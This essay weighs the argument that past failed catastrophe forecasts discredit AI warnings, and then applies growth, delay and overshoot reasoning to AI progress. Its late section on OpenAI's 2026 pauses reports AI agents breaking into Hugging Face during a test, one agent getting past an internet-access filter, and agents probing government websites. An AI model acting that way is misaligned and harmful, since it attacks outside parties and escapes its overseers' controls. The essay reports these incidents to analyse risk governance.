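1. Experts have predicted catastrophe before, as in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).
2. The catastrophe did not come.
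3. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
4. So warnings about AI are probably wrong.

The conclusion is only that AI warnings will probably fail, so one earlier alarm that came true does not refute it. The argument's strength depends on how many past cases there are, how they turned out, and how closely AI resembles them.

### Who makes the argument

*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, an Issues & Insights editorial of 11 September 2026, is a typical example. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, had written that week that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The editors replied that they would worry if they had not heard so many such predictions before. They cited Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years, and President Carter's 1977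 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. They added that US oil reserves have grown by 28 percent since Carter spoke.

Other writers use climate change as the precedent. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that the dates in climate forecasts passed while the demands for government control remained, and that some of the same people now warn about AI. One of them is Bill McKibben, who wrote an early book on climate change in 1989 and in 2023 signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

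*The Limits to Growth* is the main example in Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025), which attributes much of the book's authority to the novelty of computer models in 1972. The book has a smaller role in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which places resource depletion and pollution in a series of predicted catastrophes with nuclear war, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. The Palladium essay is more careful than the others, because it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. It asks why so many people always believe that technology is about to destroy civilisation.

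People used the same argument against climate warnings before they used it against AI. A post on a University of Oxford ethics blog describes sceptics who cited the famines Ehrlich had predicted, and talk in the 1970s of a new ice age, to cast doubt on fears about the climate. The world has kept warming, so the argument would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to doubt the warming, though not someone who used it only against the most extreme forecasts.

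### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The list gained an odd entry on Friday 13 November 2026. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had given that as the date when the human population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

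They began with the ordinary equation for a population *N*, in which births and deaths are both proportional to *N*:

d*N*/d*t* = *a* × *N*

Here *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. Von Foerster and his students argued that among humans *a* rises with *N*, because people cooperate and invent more when there are more of them. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the resulting equation as:

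d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1 + *k*)

The authors fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best value of *k* was about 1. With *k* equal to 1, the solution is:

*N* = 1 ÷ [*a*₀ × (*T* − *t*)]

*T* is a fixed date. As *t* gets close to it, the denominator shrinks to zero and *N* goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years left, the population needed about 33 years to double, then 17, then 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The fitted version was:

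*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The date had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. Von Foerster picked the exact day, which was his own birthday, as Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) points out.

| Date | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
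| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The formula did very well for three decades. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to its doomsday date. But the historian Alan MacEachern says the population fell behind around 1993, in an essay republished by Mapping Ignorance as *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

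The failure was visible earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires yearly growth of about 1 divided by the number of years left, which by 1987 was 2.5 percent. Actual population had grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 1970. In the Slovene article *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*, the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen says that growth peaked in the early 1960s, so von Foerster's picture was correct only until about then. Readers who compared only population totals would have kept believing the formula for about thirty years after growth began to slow.

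Demographers objected then that the doubling time could not shrink without limit, if only because a pregnancy takes nine months. Under the formula, it would have fallen below nine months in about May 2025.

### What von Foerster meant

Some people took the forecast literally. In 1961, Keay's *Future Of The Human Race "Standing Room Only," Scientists Predict* introduced it to New Zealand newspaper readers as the result of a recent scientific paper. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) calls it "dead wrong" and says that fears about AI have revived talk of doomsday.

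Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, disagrees in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster and says it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that people cannot forecast an adaptive system by extending past data, and that humanity should limit its growth before finite resources did.

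The paper supports him. Pielke (2026) notes in *Doomsday Friday* that the paper runs the equation backwards to a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. It also calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Scientists who meant the date seriously would hardly have drawn attention to these results. In 1962 the same scientists published a second paper in *Science*, with a title that contrasted "projections" with "forecasts".

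Still, the joke had a serious purpose. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population at a chosen level, and he thought heavy taxes on families with more than two children were a comparatively painless way to do it. MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for a second article, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and found nothing to suggest that he wanted coercion. After a woman in Nova Scotia described the misery of unwanted pregnancies, von Foerster wrote to her in December 1960 that he agreed with all she said. A heavy tax on a third child is arguably coercive, so MacEachern's verdict seems a little generous.

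Population growth slowed without the peoplo-stat. Families chose to have fewer children as incomes and schooling rose, and the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The paper is therefore a better example of a curve that fitted for centuries and then stopped fitting than of experts predicting doom. Its forecast depended on a condition that failed, and the researchers did not believe in the date themselves.

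### Birchenall's reflection and the Vienna conference

The economist Javier Birchenall drew that lesson in *Science* in 2026. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports his view that the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing demographic phase as a universal law. He parodied that mistake by forecasting that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108 if Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 percent a year were universal. At a constant 0.77 percent, about 2 million people would still be alive then, so he must have assumed something more. He would apply the same caution to AI, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

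The same article quotes Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, who told the Austrian news agency APA that the formula may also have captured something real. Larger populations produce more knowledge, which improves technology and keeps more people alive, so the population grows again. That loop weakened once child mortality was low and people wanted only about two children. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, retold the story in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) recorded. He speculated that AI could restart the loop, because an economy could then turn wealth directly into more researchers. Birchenall's caution also applies to Alexander's idea, but it does not show which phase AI is in.

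On 12 and 13 November the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a conference on what it called the sense and nonsense of end-of-the-world predictions. Topics in the programme, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, ranged from the mathematics of singularities to the "necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, lists superintelligent computers and killer robots among the threats on the agenda.

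In the discussion, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, was more worried that AI would worsen problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. Participants also discussed whether warnings backfire. Frightening forecasts from AI companies can work as advertising, by persuading governments and investors that whoever builds the technology will gain an overwhelming advantage. Participants cited the warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer as counterexamples, since those led to international action.

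### What the experts predicted

Lists of failed prophecies mix several kinds of claim. Ehrlich's famine forecast was a dated prediction, and it was wrong. Issues & Insights also quotes Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. The five years are a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, and the quotation gives no date for extinction. The sentence about oil in Carter's speech was conditional on consumption continuing to rise by 5 percent a year, so he was making the same calculation as the reserve table in *The Limits to Growth*. The 1972 report's warning was also conditional, and the period it covers will not end for decades.

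Coxon's statement is also weaker than a prediction. He wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the people building it believe this. If no such catastrophe has happened by 2030, that will count against anyone who thought it likely, but hardly against someone who gave it a 5 percent chance.

People have not always expected new technology to end the world. The investor Sarah Guo told a New York Times conference in 2024 that they once expected it even of trains and electricity. But the Palladium essay, which is itself unsympathetic to predictions of doom, finds no popular fear of this kind in the first or second Industrial Revolution. The nearest thing was the "coal question", the worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end. People did fear that railways would drive passengers mad and that overhead wires would electrocute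 them, but not that either would wipe out humanity.

A fair list of expert predictions that civilisation would end by a stated date, whatever anyone did, would be much shorter than the lists in circulation. It would still have some entries, because Ehrlich's forecasts come close to fitting that description.

### Whether the catastrophes failed to come

Some alarms did not come true because people acted on them. The ozone layer is the clearest case, for the reasons given earlier. The Economist's reporter credits the models behind the 2020 pandemic lockdowns with preventing the worst outcomes they had projected, but this case is weaker because nobody can observe the same pandemic without the lockdowns.

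Critics' lists leave out warnings that came true. Public-health experts warned for years that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, and Covid-19 killed millions. Engineers warned that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and one did in 2005. Whole societies have also collapsed, as the Western Roman Empire did after centuries of political turmoil and military defeat.

A missed date does not show that the danger was imaginary. Pielke recalls that seismologists gave a 95 percent probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, within a certain period, but the period passed without one. The earthquake came in 2004, more than a decade later.

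He also describes the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. Forecasters expected the Red River to rise to 49 feet, and residents took comfort from having survived 48.8 feet in 1979. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion in damage. The residents relied on the same reasoning as the argument about failed alarms, and it proved wrong because the flood was larger than any they had experienced.

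Only survivors can list past alarms about extinction, so every alarm on the list will look false, even if the danger was real. If ten past dangers had each carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would see the same ten false alarms as if the dangers had been imaginary. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can learn anything about the risk of extinction from the fact that it has not happened. Some conclude that they cannot. Others hold that a person is more likely to exist in a world where more people survive, which would make survival ordinary evidence of low risk.

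Nobody would be left to record that a warning of extinction had come true, but this gives only limited support to people worried about AI, because few of the earlier alarms concerned extinction. Famines, oil shortages and the collapse in World3 would all have left plenty of people to write about them, so this argument does not excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions.

### What a run of failures is worth

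How much confidence should a long run of failures give? Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, derived a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that initially every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*. The weighted average of *p* is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1 ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)], divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The result is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

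After 50 false alarms and no true ones, the chance that the next alarm is true is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. This supports the critics' conclusion that the next alarm is probably false. But few people would board a plane with a 1.9 percent chance of crashing. If the alarm concerns extinction, a 1/52 chance means an expected 160 million deaths among 8.3 billion people. It would take 998 false alarms and no true ones to lower the chance to one in a thousand.

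Removing ten averted or undecided cases from the list of 50 failures barely changes the chance that the next warning comes true. With the remaining 40 failures, it is 2.4 percent. Adding ten warnings that came true to the original 50 failures raises it to 11/62, or 18 percent. Defenders of AI warnings therefore gain little by arguing over whether the ozone treaty prevented the predicted harm, and much more by asking why the critics' list includes no warnings about pandemics or floods.

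The rule also treats every alarm as a separate trial with the same chance of coming true, but fifty articles about overpopulation are closer to one trial than to fifty. The result depends on what one counts as a trial. After *n* trials without an event, the rule gives the chance of at least one in the next *m* trials as *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting the 81 years since 1945 as trials without human extinction gives a 55 percent chance of extinction in the next century. Counting the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed is equally correct arithmetic but gives 0.03 percent, more than a thousand times lower.

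The "doomsday argument" counts people instead of years. It estimates how long humanity will last by treating each person's place in the order of all human births as if it were random. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) uses a version of it to put the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a century. Simpson reports the same result under two rival assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. The result still depends on treating birth order as random, which many people reject.

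### Which past cases AI resembles

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. An insurer can confidently use a base rate because next year's drivers will be much like last year's. A forecast about AI depends mostly on the choice of reference class, which the critics do not defend.

In 2024 Scott Alexander attacked the argument in a blog post, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, named for old scares about coffee. He could not work out what such stories should prove. They show that people sometimes fear things that turn out fine, which nobody disputes. One story about coffee is not enough to show that fears usually come to nothing, and anyone can answer it with a fear that came true. To make the argument work, a critic needs a fair count, or a reason why AI is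 more like coffee than like the dangers that were real. Alexander is right about the usual form of the argument, in which someone names two or three embarrassing examples and stops, but a critic who produced a fair count would have answered him.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a base rate is useful only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. In their view, no past event resembles AI causing human extinction closely enough, so anyone who picks a reference class is relying on intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics criticising people who announce a 10 or 50 percent chance of doom, but their reasoning weakens the argument from failed alarms just as much. If no suitable reference class exists,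 wrong forecasts about famine and oil do not provide a base rate for AI. They concluded that governments should not base policy on such numbers, not that the risk is zero.

Their position may be slightly too strong. A reference class can be too loose to yield a probability and still show something about how experts go wrong. Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* both underestimated how people would adapt, so it is reasonable to check whether forecasters of AI catastrophe make the same mistake.

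The best defence of the critics' analogy concerns the people who sound alarms and those who listen. The Palladium essay argues that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", which would explain why such beliefs spread whether or not they are true. If a loud public alarm has a 90 percent chance of arising when a danger is real and a 60 percent chance when it is not, hearing the alarm should raise a 2 percent estimate of the danger to only about 3 percent. If both chances were 90 percent, the alarm would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 2 percent. Showing that people love stories of doom therefore removes a reason for believing one, but it is not evidence of safety.

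It also matters who raises the alarm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists who understood the machine explained why it would not. Some of the warnings about AI come from people who build the systems. The Dossier's complaint about McKibben, an environmental writer, is a fair reason to discount him but not Coxon. Experts can be collectively wrong, and those who work for AI companies may gain from making the technology sound powerful. Even so, a list of failed alarms loses useful information if it groups lawsuits by outsiders with warnings by insiders.

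### A modest version

A more defensible argument is that forecasts of civilisational disaster have a poor enough record, and find an audience easily enough, that a new one should not by itself justify very costly action. On this view, people who want such action should first produce evidence about the danger from AI in particular. The argument does not depend on the warnings being probably false.

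This version survives most of the objections because it does not depend on an exact base rate and is consistent with some alarms having been real. It also takes into account the harm people do when they act on a false alarm. Governments that feared a catastrophe from overpopulation sterilised people by force, and the catastrophe did not come.

How much evidence to ask for depends on the cost of the action. If the warning is true with probability *p*, and an action removes a share *f* of the danger, then it is worth taking when:

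*p* × *f* × loss > cost

With *p* at 1/52 and *f* at one tenth, the action is worth up to 1/520 of the loss. Even at the critics' own rate, that easily justifies testing AI models before release, investigating accidents and planning for emergencies. Halting a whole industry costs far more. Someone who values human survival highly enough could use this formula to justify even that, but the formula would then justify almost any measure against anything called an extinction risk. The modest version of the argument is strongest here, because a probability based only on counting old alarms is too weak to support a sacrifice of that size.

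The evidence should concern the mechanism, not the fact that another prominent person has become worried. The ozone case shows that this standard can work, because governments acted soon after measurements confirmed the chemists' theory, but the damage had already begun by then. Waiting was tolerable because the ozone layer thinned slowly and could recover, so a critic who asks for the same patience about AI has to argue that its harms would also be slow and reversible.

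## Exponential growth, delay and overshoot applied to AI

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) argues against waiting for proof. If something grows exponentially and people respond late, it may be far beyond the safe level by the time they act. Several people who worry about AI have borrowed this argument, although few discuss the book in any detail.

### Writers who treat the report as a precedent

*Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* makes the closest comparison. It was written by a contributor to the online forum LessWrong about forty years after the book appeared, for a project that asked "Can we know what to do about AI?" It compares Meadows and colleagues with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about AI more capable than people. Both were concerned with a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that might arrive with little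 notice. Both also faced an audience that expected growth to be linear.

The writer admired the caution of *The Limits to Growth* and thought that critics and sympathisers had both misrepresented it. That is mostly fair, but the writer is wrong to say in the notes that the book made hardly any strong claims and no policy recommendations. It stated that growth would certainly stop within a century, and it advised limiting population and capital.

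One reader commented that "Limits to Growth" and "Unfriendly AI" were like rivals for the worst existential risk, with each camp suspicious of the other's disaster. The reader thought the two camps had a lot in common, since both take exponential trends seriously while most of society does not.

The two warnings can also conflict. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, introduced a guest's warnings about AI in 2024 by saying he expected energy and other limits to arrive first. If he is right, those limits would prevent an AI disaster, so someone who fully accepts World3's standard run has less reason to fear AI.

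Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, argues that people who mock "AI doomers" overlook a serious, decades-old tradition of thought about technology and disaster. He includes in it the 1972 report and a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. Tainter held that societies become more complex until the added complexity is no longer worth the resources it uses, and that a shock can then make them collapse. He also thought that no country could choose to slow its own growth, because a rival would then dominate it. This point applies to AI more directly than anything in World3, which models the world as a whole, without rival countries. Butterick leaves open whether AI is a new risk or a new form of an old one.

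In March 2026 more than thirty leaders from think tanks, universities and civil society groups signed an open letter asking the United Nations for a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They fear that advanced forms of AGI will rewrite their own code and develop goals beyond human control. Paul Shrivastava, a signatory and the Club of Rome's co-president, makes the delay argument in the Club's announcement, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), saying that by the time a threat becomes undeniable, there is much less time left to act on it. He doesn't mention the 1972 report, but Heinonen's blog post for the Club, *All we need is futures resilience* (2023), calls it a pioneering early warning and names climate change and AI as the two outstanding existential risks. The Club notes that the post gives only its author's views.

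The people who built World3 made none of these statements. Heinberg's *Dennis Meadows on the 50th anniversary* reports that only two of the book's four authors, Dennis Meadows and Randers, were still active by the fiftieth anniversary. The Club of Rome also stresses that its history is distinct from the report's, so its co-president's opinion of AGI is not the MIT team's view.

The essayist John Michael Greer (2022) does not mention AI, but he clearly and briefly states the argument these writers borrow, that exponential growth brings a crisis sooner than people expect and delays make it a mistake to wait for the crisis before acting. He also argues that World3 will be right about the next fifty years because it was right about the last fifty. That does not follow, since scenarios that later diverge fit the early data about equally well. People who apply the report to AI can use its account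 of growth and delay, but World3's past accuracy adds little to their case.

### World3's parts and their counterparts in AI

| Part | In World3 | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Growing stock | Industrial capital | Chips and algorithms, which together determine what AI can do |
| Reinforcing loop | Factories make goods, some of which become new factories | AI speeds up AI research, and sales of AI pay for more chips |
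| Limit | Resources, farmland, the environment's ability to absorb pollution | People's ability to test, understand and control AI systems |
| Balancing loops | Rising extraction costs, hunger | Harder research, shortages, responses to incidents, regulation, pauses |
| Delays | 20 years before pollution does harm, 20 years to develop new technology | Building the next model, noticing harm, passing and enforcing laws |
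| Damage to the limit | Erosion of soil | Loss of the skills people need to oversee AI |

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate AI capability from algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used in training. Capability is therefore not strictly a stock, but efficiency is, and research adds to it. They measure efficiency by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Algorithms do not wear out as chips do, so AI would stay about as capable if research stopped, whereas World3's capital shrinks when investment stops.

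In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the reinforcing loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers working together, rather than through a single AI rewriting itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next. A growing share of work done by AI therefore does not prove that the loop is strong. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. That could reflect a powerful loop, or programmers handing over the easier part of their work.

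The limit is the hardest part to find an AI counterpart for, because safety research can raise it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Capability and safety knowledge together determine the level of danger. A regulator caps that danger and sets a deadline. Because computing power keeps growing while the lab holds back, a lab that starts late can still keep to the usual schedule with a small share of its computers and spend the rest on safety. In this model, a pause raises the limit only if the lab uses the time to learn how to make AI safe.

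People could also lower the limit by relying on AI too much. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses Forrester's feedback loops to study how people might come to depend on AI for hard decisions. If dependence made them worse at judging the answers, they would be damaging their own ability to control AI, as overgrazing deer damage their pasture.

### How strong the reinforcing loop is

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of a loop as an elasticity. This is the percentage by which further improvement speeds up when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate gradually falls. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises without any new inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

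World3's capital loop has an elasticity of exactly 1 while resources are plentiful, because doubling the number of factories doubles investment. Von Foerster's doomsday formula for population had an elasticity of 2, so it reached infinity at a fixed date.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and acceleration requires that:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

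The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple every year, so they set the return at 1. A model gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when the computing power behind it rises by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. One extra index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 percent.

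They estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research depends on more than engineers' work. If the true figure were 2, the gain would be about 4 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

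This result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent gain would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and the gain per point appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper (METR (2026)), Cunningham and a colleague at METR describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

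Bottlenecks slow the loop. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest. Suppose a system spends half its computing power on each of two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and no further progress on that step can make the system more than twice as efficient. Growth may therefore come in spurts. People may also stop the loop for political reasons. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

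Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the better research that it makes possible. His measure is a reproduction number *R*, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below. However fast the underlying research goes, that extra gain can't double in less than:

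length of a cycle × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*

With six-month cycles, an *R* of 2 gives a shortest possible doubling time of six months, and an *R* of 1.2 gives almost two years. Delay here slows the growth, whereas delay in World3's pollution loop holds back the harm that would warn people while emissions continue to rise. The outcome depends on which loop has the delays, so saying that AI "has delays" is not enough to show that it will overshoot.

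Burtsev also shows that rapid progress does not prove self-amplification, since more money and more researchers can produce the same curve. Self-amplification can also start unnoticed, because the extra growth when *R* first passes 1 is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. World3's extraction curve similarly gives little warning.

### Delay measured in doublings

Governments usually take years to respond to a new technology. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a state law on AI, in July 2026, and the first audits under it are due in 2028, at least 18 months later. The table uses the earlier formula 2^(*d*/*T*), in which *d* is the delay and *T* the doubling time, to show how much several quantities grow during a delay if present trends continue. Cunningham and colleagues collected the three middle figures, and Anthropic gives the doubling time of about four months for time horizons.

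| Quantity | Growth | Delay | Doublings during the delay | Multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital in World3 | 3.9 percent a year | 20 years | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 3 times a year | 18 months | 2.4 | 5 |
| Computing power of the world's AI chips | 3.3 times a year | 18 months | 2.6 | 6 |
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4–5 times a year | 18 months | 3.0–3.5 | 8–11 |
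| Time horizon of the best models | Doubles every four months | 18 months | 4.5 | 23 |

The AI time horizon would double about 4.5 times during an 18-month legislative delay, while World3's capital would need about 80 years to double that many times. Measured in doublings, the delay is four times as long as the pollution delay in World3, even though 18 months sounds short for a law. To keep growth during the delay down to a factor of 2.2, people would have to respond in about four and a half months.

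The factor of 23 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which would give a factor of about 70. The seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025 gives a factor of 6. METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best model had already reached. Those tasks could not confirm a horizon 23 times as long, which would be about nine working weeks.

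Even a correct figure would not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly in software. A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, and the AI argument has no equivalent of World3's table for converting pollution into lost harvests. Whether growth appears exponential also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024, which is linear growth. Cunningham and colleagues turn it into an exponential quantity by definition.

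The 18 months also cover only part of society's response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots, distinguishes the time people take to notice an effect, the time institutions take to act and the time it takes to adjust who bears the costs. Illinois's 18 months are part of the time institutions take to act, and they leave out the years before the governor signed the law. But companies, courts, customers and insurers can respond before any audit.

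### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in August and September are the best evidence that a response can come much sooner. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

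The next incident came about three weeks later, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

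These responses took between five days and a month. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by 3 percent in five days and by 19 percent in a month, so the balancing loop was fast compared with the growth of capability. But it was slow compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days and which OpenAI traced to its own agents a week after it ended. For harm that agents can do in days, the important delay is the time it takes to detect them, and slower AI progress would not shorten it.

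The company also acted only after something had gone wrong, and resumed work before the next incident. This looks like the man adjusting his shower, though two incidents are too few to establish a cycle. Reacting to mistakes after they happen works as long as each one is small enough to recover from.

If one company pauses, its rivals may use the pause to move ahead, as Tainter's argument suggests. The pause may also slow them, because companies learn from each other's improvements, an effect that Burtsev's model includes. Suppose that each of two companies has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each then reaches 1.1, and their progress amplifies itself, which would not happen at either company alone. If one stops, the other drops back to 0.7 and continues to improve without the amplification. Nobody has measured these transfers, so the example shows only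 that a pause by one company could have some effect even if its rivals do not join in.

### Published models of AI with feedback loops

Several researchers have used system dynamics to study AI, but often for questions other than loss of control. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) adds data centres to the 2004 edition of World3 and finds that the model's pollution responds as expected. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how soon growing demand would exhaust the earth's energy, and support this with a system dynamics simulation. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent, cutting its doubling time from 23 years to 5. Both works extend the original worry about resources. Moosavihaghighi, in *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life*, describes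 an ongoing study of wider changes to society.

Some economic models include loops similar to World3's capital loop. A RAND model adds competition between two economies trying to develop AGI. Better technology leads to wider use, from which the leader learns how to improve it and earns money for more hardware.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) comes closer to AI risk. Its stock is AI capacity, some of which AI agents divert from the work their owners want. In one example, the chance of a serious loss is 4.88 percent per period. When a loss occurs, the economy can afford less AI, and capacity falls by 20 percent. Useful AI is then scarcer, so the agents have more reason to do productive work, and the chance of another loss falls to 2.97 percent. Saving rebuilds the stock, and the risk rises again. Like Wang and Zhi's predator-prey model, this system goes through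 repeated crises without a permanent collapse, because the model assumes that society always survives the loss and can invest again.

Simulations of this kind could still be useful for testing rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and recommends it for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction. Meadows and colleagues described the purpose of World3 in much the same way.

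### Mechanism and resemblance

The comparison of delay with doubling time applies to AI because the mechanism needs only a growing quantity and a late response. The loop from sales to chips also works like World3's investment loop, except that investors fund much of the growth in expectation of future returns. AI also speeds up AI research, but on present estimates this loop is probably not strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. The delay argument doesn't depend on it, because time horizons have grown quickly through the work of human researchers and increasing computing power.

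So far, the limit in the AI argument only resembles the one in World3. World3 has a stock of resources and a curve for the cost of extracting them, so anyone can calculate when growth stops, however doubtful the numbers are. Nobody has a comparable measure of how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. The analogy with collapse is even looser. In World3, industry declines because factories wear out faster than society can replace them. An AI catastrophe would need a different cause, such as systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and can resist correction.

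The Limits to Growth therefore gives people worried about AI a good reason to shorten delays before they know where the limit is. Faster reporting of incidents and tests that measure longer tasks would be worth having even if the limit is far away. Showing that a catastrophe is likely requires evidence about how AI systems behave, which a growth curve can't provide.

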